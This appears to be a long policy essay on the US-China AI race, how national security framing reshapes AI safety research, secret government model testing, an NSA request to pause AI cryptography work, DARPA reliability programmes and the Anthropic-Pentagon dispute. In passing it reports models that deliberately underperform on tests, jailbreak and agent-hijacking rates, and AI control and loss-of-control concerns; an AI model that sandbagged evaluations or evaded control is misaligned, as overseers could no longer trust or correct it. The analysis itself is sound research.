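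The political scientist James Fearon concludes that a country with far better AI and a much larger economy still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse that under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

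If Fearon is right that AI won't give the leading country a decisive advantage, a country that comes second can still defend itself, so a few months' delay for testing would do it much less harm. Fearon expects the main danger to come from individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to turn a society against itself. Both countries would face that danger, and safety measures could reduce it. If AI does give a decisive advantage, each month of delay matters more, but so do signs that a rival is about to win. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. An analysis from the Lowy Institute describes how a state might also be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival can launch one.

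Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, the danger of a first strike would remain because leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Experts do not agree on what to believe. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody confident of predicting how AI would affect security. They list the possibility of a decisive advantage among the open questions, a far more tentative position than the one in OpenAI's submission to the White House eleven months earlier.

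Some of Trump's officials do not expect AGI soon and define victory differently. For Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American chips, software and standards. A country that loses this contest loses sales and influence. That matters, but it is a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe than losing a race to AGI would be. This kind of contest also has different implications for regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DoorDash, the delivery company, planned to give routine work to cheap Chinese models that it could run itself. A group of senators had warned that an opaque government process could make American models look as if they might be shut down suddenly. Customers with that worry need clear and predictable rules rather than no rules.

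### Whether China is close behind, and whether it is racing

On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri takes these figures from Stanford's *AI Index*. They exaggerate the convergence somewhat, because any gap on a test shrinks as both models approach full marks, but they still support the claim that China was close.

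China's progress in AI weakens the argument for dropping safety rules to stay ahead. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. China still caught up, through cheaper training methods, openly published models and researchers changing employers. An advantage that large did not keep China behind, so the few months gained by skipping a safety test probably won't either.

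The best answer to Abiri is that past leads are a poor guide to future ones. Leads may fade while people do most of the research but start to grow once AI does most of it. Amadori and colleagues note that even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who calls the race story a dangerous fiction, considers such a change plausible. We cannot predict from 2024 benchmark gaps whether it will happen.

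Public evidence suggests that China's government is not trying to reach AGI first. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a large state project would probably require. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

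Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it, though Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. President Xi told officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI strategic. Outsiders see little of what the Chinese leadership discusses, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

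China's intentions could also change quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected China to be a formidable opponent *if* the Chinese Communist Party mobilised. A government that waited for proof of a Chinese AGI project might find out too late. This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and protecting American models from theft. It is a weaker argument against testing those models, because a country can test its models while taking these precautions.

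### Whether safety measures slow development

Some safety rules clearly do slow companies down. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE for about six months while regulators finished a compulsory security assessment. Abiri uses this case to show that China regulates AI. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that China would obviously not burden its companies the way President Biden's order on AI had burdened American ones, but China had required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023.

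The delay depends heavily on how the rule works. Later Chinese models passed the same kind of check within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Abiri adds examples from other industries. British financial companies that tested products under the regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress changed how the agency worked. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules generally encourage innovation.

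These examples show that a government can often get the same protection with less delay, but not that safety rules cause no delay. The British and American cases compare a quick regulator with a slow one, and a company with no regulator might have been faster still. Bad design makes rules more burdensome. By one estimate that Abiri cites, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year. Someone who opposes a particular AI rule because of China should therefore be able to estimate how many weeks of delay it would cause, though slogans about winning seldom come with such an estimate.

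### Whether getting there faster makes a country safer

Abiri mainly argues that dropping safety rules weakens national security even if the rules do slow development. The argument depends on AI spreading quickly. If rivals and criminals obtain a new capability a few months after its inventor, the inventor gets a brief advantage and everyone then lives with the danger. Abiri expects this to lead to more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later, AI could help people build biological weapons, though governments can make this harder by requiring companies to assess their models and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, the result could be AI that nobody controls.

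Much of the case for American safety rules is a forecast, and the rules do not bind Chinese developers. If a dangerous model can come from either country, careful American companies remove only part of the danger, and Americans may face the rest with weaker AI of their own. That is a strong argument for seeking an agreement with China. It supports dropping the American rules only if the danger from American models is small or a better American model would give real protection.

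Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in racing: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the technology. A country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control has not won, even if it is ahead of China. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already made much of the same argument in *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

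People who think the race is real reply that a lead can be used for safety. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States first make its victory certain, then offer China a share of AI's benefits in a deal under which both countries would accept limits on AI's spread. Amodei imagined a group of democracies that stayed ahead and traded access to AI for reform. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions and still win. People who hold this view also believe that a Chinese lead could make an authoritarian system permanent. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, has warned that AI surveillance could give a totalitarian government unshakable control.

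This plan requires the leader to slow down at the right moment, which is difficult if it cannot tell how far ahead it is. The plan also assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence, which safety research cannot yet reliably ensure. Amodei himself told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown.

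Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but competitors in a hurry have good reasons to keep secrets.

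### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that talk of a race with China could start one. If Washington announces a race for dominance, Chinese officials who favour caution lose influence, and their government may speed up AI development.

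An article in Transformer, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives an example. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. A self-fulfilling race would begin this way, but this is one person's remark. Xi's call to take the high ground came years before the plan, and American controls on chip exports may have worried Beijing more than any speech.

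*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, also challenges the race framing. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the framing is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. Companies profit from the story, but this does not make it false. Some people who tell it sincerely fear a Chinese victory, and the US and Chinese governments do compete over chips, markets and weapons.

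### Whether race talk changes minds

People who lobby in Washington believe that invoking China persuades officials. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. The investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favoured AI regulation changed their tone when he raised China and began to talk about helping American companies win. Andreessen opposes most AI regulation, so he has an interest in describing his argument as persuasive, and his account does not show how those officials later voted.

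Surveys suggest that the public favours safety measures. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study in seven countries, used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies whose features the researchers vary at random. On average, people in every country preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. Across the whole study, they also preferred international rules to national ones on average. According to Fortune, much of Trump's own movement favoured AI regulation in May 2026, even as he postponed his order.

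Losing to China is a more serious worry than losing some innovation, so people who favor safety over innovation might favor it less if they were told that safety measures could let China win. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, a 2024 survey, asked how likely an AI arms race was to lead to war between the United States and China, and how much losing an AI race would affect society. It did not test whether reminding people of China changed the policies they supported. To test this, researchers would have to show a passage about the race to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then ask everyone about the same safety rule. They would need to repeat the test with officials, who hear the argument far more often and from people they know.

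### Opposition to rules and cuts to research

Blocking a safety rule is different from cutting safety research, though critics often treat the race argument as a threat to safety in general. There is good evidence that the argument contributes to opposition to safety rules. The clearest case is Trump's postponement of the order in May 2026, because he gave the lead over China as his reason on the same day. But technology investors also had commercial reasons to oppose the order, and he might have postponed it even without the argument about China.

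There is much less evidence that the argument has reduced funding for safety research. The 2021 commission wanted more public money for AI research, and the companies made proposals in 2025 about rules, energy, copyright and government contracts. Neither called for smaller safety budgets. Coefficient Giving doubled its safety commitments in 2025, while the White House was making dominance over China its stated goal. The foundation had also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which helped shape President Biden's policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips.

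Safety research may still have lost priority. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as defence companies urged it to keep up with China, and the government's safety spending may not have risen as fast. Opposition to rules may also reduce demand for safety research. A law like SB 1047 would have required companies to test their models, and they would have needed people to design the tests and study the results. Without such a law, companies can decide how much of that work to pay for.

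## How a national security purpose changes which safety research is done

Fear of China can also slow AI research. In late 2026, some American intelligence officials worried that China might steal AI companies' unpublished work on breaking encryption, and the government reportedly asked the companies to pause that work. Officials who treat AI as a national security matter have powers and expertise that ordinary regulators lack. They also favour research on some dangers over others and restrict who can see the results.

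### How an issue becomes a matter of national security

Political scientists call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). In ordinary politics, people argue about an issue and weigh it against other things they want. An issue starts to leave ordinary politics when someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that it threatens the survival of something people value. The declaration succeeds only if its audience, which may be voters, legislators or other officials, accepts emergency measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy or spending without debate.

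A securitised threat may be real. The theory tries to explain why some dangers are treated as security emergencies and others aren't. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism in most countries, but governments don't classify road safety research. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergency treatment cuts off debate about whether the measures are working.

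The US government began by naming the threats from AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of powerful models. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

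The government first gave model testing to CAISI, a civilian centre in the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects classified networks, now does much of this work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down.

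The third step, in which funding shifts toward the threat, is harder to observe because the NSA's budget is secret. The agency's headquarters has tens of thousands of staff, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny. The government may therefore have moved safety testing to an agency that was already well funded, without spending much more on the testing.

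When safety research serves national security, some topics and researchers drop out. American security clearances normally require citizenship, which excludes many of the AI researchers who work in the United States. People who do get access usually cannot publish what they learn, and academics need publications to get jobs.

### Which topics gain and which lose

A security agency that can pay for only one of two projects will probably test whether a new model helps a beginner grow a dangerous virus, rather than investigate why chatbots flatter users and agree with their false beliefs. It will probably do so even if flattery turns out to hurt more people, because the virus project involves an obvious enemy and its result could justify delaying a release, while the harm from flattery involves no enemy and is spread over millions of conversations.

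Security agencies are drawn to research on cyberattacks, model theft and the abilities of foreign models, but not to research on bias and other social harms. Alignment research is harder to classify. An AI system that escaped human control would certainly be a security problem, but a project on how models acquire their goals could take years and might produce no findings about the model due for release next month.

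Technical progress could cause the same shift in topics. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du note in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that early AI safety governance concentrated on misinformation, bias, deepfakes and privacy. They argue that the most important change since then is in what AI systems can do. AI agents can now write and run code, obtain passwords and act on other computer systems, so even a government with no interest in rivalry would have reason to study cyberattacks more than it did in 2023.

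### What the testing bodies have published

The published work of CAISI and UK AISI fits only part of this account. In late 2024, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names, they published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not bias. The testing of frontier models therefore focused mainly on security before Trump returned to office.

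The institutes' other work at that time did include social harms. In November 2024, the international network of AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. Four months later, Wired reported that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from outside research partners. It asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead, a change that technical progress cannot easily explain.

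CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) shows what a security purpose added. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked by malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. These results are useful to anyone choosing a model. But CAISI also compared the models' performance and cost, which is information about trade competition rather than safety. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, so the government still researched political bias when the bias was Chinese.

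Britain's technology minister said in 2025 that the renamed UK AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute nevertheless launched an international fund for alignment research that July. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered cyberattacks and biology, but also models that deliberately do badly on tests. The report included a survey in which a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

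The British and American governments removed "safety" from their AI institutes' names within four months of each other, and both institutes could see the same technical progress. Only the British institute made alignment research a major public programme, so a security purpose does not require a government to drop that research. A government can treat the loss of control over AI as a security threat in its own right and fund long-term research on it.

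### The end of CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) attributed the news to The Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. The order is not public, but in November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the centre's independence from the White House.

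There are legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. If a report ranks AI models by their skill at finding software flaws, criminals can use it to choose a model. Rival governments can also use it to learn how far ahead American companies are. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous if a small lead is likely to decide it.

A government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish its methods and main findings. CAISI did roughly this when it evaluated DeepSeek's models. Readers could see which models it had compared and on which tests, and could object if they thought the comparison was unfair. If CAISI tells only officials and the developer that a model is safe, nobody else can check for mistakes. Outside researchers also lose tests they could have reused, and the public has to rely more on companies' descriptions of their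 own products.

### The testing framework that nobody outside could read

In May 2026, Trump called off an order that included voluntary safety testing, but by August his administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. In early August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

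Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the government's AI evaluation framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on the lawsuit in early September. The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, although the pages identified two of the officials involved.

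The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. The office sent its refusal to Protect Democracy in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret rules were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". An official could, for example, delay one company's model and approve a political ally's equally dangerous one. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and nobody outside the administration can tell whether it treated their developers equally without seeing the criteria.

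The government has a better reason to keep its test questions secret than its procedures. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them without making it safer. That risk is a poor reason to hide which agency decides, how long it may take and whether a company can appeal. Safety researchers also need to know in general terms what the government measures, or they cannot tell which dangers it has missed.

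### The request to pause research on encryption

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. RSA, a widely used method, depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very long number. Engineers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could solve such problems. NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics, and most organisations thought they had years to switch to them.

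According to VandeHei, the government and the AI companies had been talking privately since the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, but did not claim that anyone had broken those methods.

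The New York Times reported the next day, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the story by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

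Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a request to pause or announce that they had paused.

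It is still unclear exactly what the NSA asked for. VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause. Some kind of request is likely, since two outlets with inside sources reported one, though they may have spoken to the same people.

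A pause could be useful because the world cannot replace its encryption quickly. An order Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to replace theirs, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, but most organisations have less expertise. If the companies worked out a complete attack and China stole it, almost everyone would be exposed for years.

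The case against a pause is that other researchers can find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The companies cited her in their statement and added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing AI research. They also described their cryptography work as a safety measure, since it lets them find out what a model can do before they release it. If the research were paused, a company could therefore release a model without knowing that it can break codes.

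The value of a pause depends mainly on how a rival would get the attack. If China could get the attack only by stealing it, a one-year American pause might delay China by a year. If Chinese researchers were about to find the attack themselves, the pause would not delay them, and American defenders would know less about what was coming. Even a successful delay would give limited protection to messages that spies have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and some of those secrets will still matter in ten years.

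Limiting the work to a small, well-guarded team seems more sensible than stopping it, because it reduces the risk of theft while defenders continue to learn. But it also gives the NSA a lot of influence over what everyone else learns. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it sometimes has a reason to keep a weakness secret. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions. The government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

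### What secrecy cost in the encryption case

NIST sets the civilian standards for encryption, but in its only statement that week it named no affected methods. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. Outside experts had to guess, and one inferred from the NSA's guidance that somebody had found an attack on elliptic-curve encryption, a common type. A former NSA official thought that people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

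This confusion could do practical harm. Soghoian fears that organisations will panic and replace their encryption too fast, which costs more than a planned change and could take important systems offline. A company that knew which method was weak could replace that one first.

Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly a few days earlier. On 30 November, it published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Within days, outside experts judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Publishing was much easier because these findings were not dangerous. But Anthropic could also have asked a group of outsiders to review the secret findings before announcing anything, which could have given the public a more trustworthy warning.

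### What security agencies offer safety research

Some safety research is impossible without a security agency. An AI company cannot easily test whether its chatbot reveals nuclear secrets, because its staff are not allowed to know them. Anthropic solved this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter that told dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy in early tests. VandeHei similarly considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test top models by attacking them and to cope with a sudden failure of encryption.

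Security agencies can also persuade politicians who dislike regulation. The Trump administration publicly opposed heavy rules on AI but, according to VandeHei, was privately holding back models. Officials who would reject a safety rule because they think it would help China may accept a delay if the NSA tells them China could steal the model.

National security can give rivals a selfish reason to make each other's AI safer. Zhang and Du argue that the United States can benefit from cooperating with China on safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing down. An AI-driven cyberattack that starts in one country can spread through software and supply chains that both use, so each government gains if the other can contain its own accidents.

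That kind of cooperation requires governments to disclose failures, and a security agency has strong reasons not to. As Zhang and Du point out, whoever reports a failure bears the downsides and may show attackers where to strike, while everyone else shares the benefit. Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on limits to AI development, because each side needs to detect cheating quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the United States tests its models under secret rules and no longer publishes the results, China can't easily tell whether an American company has slowed down or only stopped talking about its work.

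## How defence agencies fund safety research and press on company limits

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most customers to want reliable AI, because a targeting system that misreads an image can kill the wrong people. Commanders also want new AI quickly, because they fear that an enemy will use it first. The Pentagon pursues reliability mainly through research grants and speed mainly through its purchasing terms. In 2026 it launched a large research programme on reliability, a few months after blacklisting a company that considered its own product too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

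### Grants for reliability, contracts for speed

A research grant pays someone to study a problem the agency has chosen, and the work may take years. Procurement terms affect researchers less directly. If the Pentagon will buy only models that meet a certain condition, companies that want its business must assign staff to meet it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set several conditions for AI suppliers on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which will be a primary criterion for buying a model. New contracts must allow "any lawful use". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to fast adoption, and it created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.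 Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

These terms leave little time for safety research. A team that needs three months to find out how a new model fails under attack would finish two months after its deployment deadline. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment and may have meant agreement among officials as well as the behaviour of AI models.

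### What DARPA pays for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the Pentagon and has paid for work on reliable AI for about a decade. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to show users why a system made a decision. Three newer programmes deal with attacks on military AI, the design of more dependable systems, and the behaviour of frontier models.

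DARPA invited proposals for the first programme in March 2025 with *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The armed forces lack good ways to assess how vulnerable their AI systems are once in use. SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the team will test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems.

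DARPA's CLARA program, which took proposals until April 2026, combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. In planning military supplies, for example, a learned model might predict which parts will run out, while explicit rules check that the plan is possible. According to *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA ties payments to demonstrations and reports, and expects unclassified proposals.

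Of the three, AI Forge is closest to the research that AI safety groups do. DARPA launched it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation, which funds American universities, and in collaboration with CAISI. It carries out a proposal in Trump's AI Action Plan. DARPA (2026) names three research areas: interpretability, which studies how a model works internally; AI control; and robustness against attack. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a fourth, AI assurance. In its launch announcement, DARPA argued that some of this research needs both massive scale and long, mission-driven work, which neither companies nor universities can easily provide alone.

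GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but, so far, no active projects or published results. According to Griffin's *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (2026), AI Forge has 15 research challenges and will pay $750,000 to $3 million per project. Funding one project per challenge at the maximum amount would cost $45 million. Coefficient Giving committed almost eight times as much to safety in August 2026 alone.

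### How far this is alignment research

Defence research and alignment research overlap most in interpretability. A method that uses a model's internal workings to detect when it is about to fail could be useful in a drone or a chatbot. The organisers evidently expected alignment researchers to be interested, since they posted *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, a forum where many such researchers discuss their work.

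The word "control" is less reliable evidence of overlap. Alignment researchers use it to mean containing an untrusted model, but the LessWrong post describes the aim of AI Forge's control research as "ensuring reliable performance", which could include preventing ordinary software faults. GovSignals comes closer to the researchers' meaning when it asks whether people can keep authority over AI agents as missions change and the agents become more capable. A project on that question could help contain a deceptive model even if its sponsor is mainly worried about models making mistakes.

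Even if AI Forge succeeded completely, some of the safety field's questions would remain unanswered. A perfectly aligned weapon does what its commander intends, even when that is something terrible. AI Forge is also not aimed at the harms that chatbots do to ordinary users.

DARPA's *AI Forge* says the research may speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If a general is delaying a system because nobody can predict its behaviour, better prediction methods remove that reason to wait. More safety research could therefore put AI into more weapons. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether the systems' reliability grows faster than armies' dependence on them.

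### The dispute over Claude

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for more than a year before their dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

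That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He thought they might eventually prove vital to national defence, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon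 on research to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on that call. But Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

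On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

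Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, covered much less. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

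### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic provisionally in March and again, after considering the full record, on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under one of the laws. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the penalties it had added.

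The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. The Pentagon had given Anthropic work even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term, so the majority concluded that they acted because of the refusal rather than the company's criticism. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

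The majority's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but it does not explain why the government did more than switch suppliers, which Lin found hardest to justify. The majority accepted that safety restrictions could themselves be dangerous. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

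The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the law that the appeals court considered, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors have no dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, while that request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

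### How other companies changed their terms

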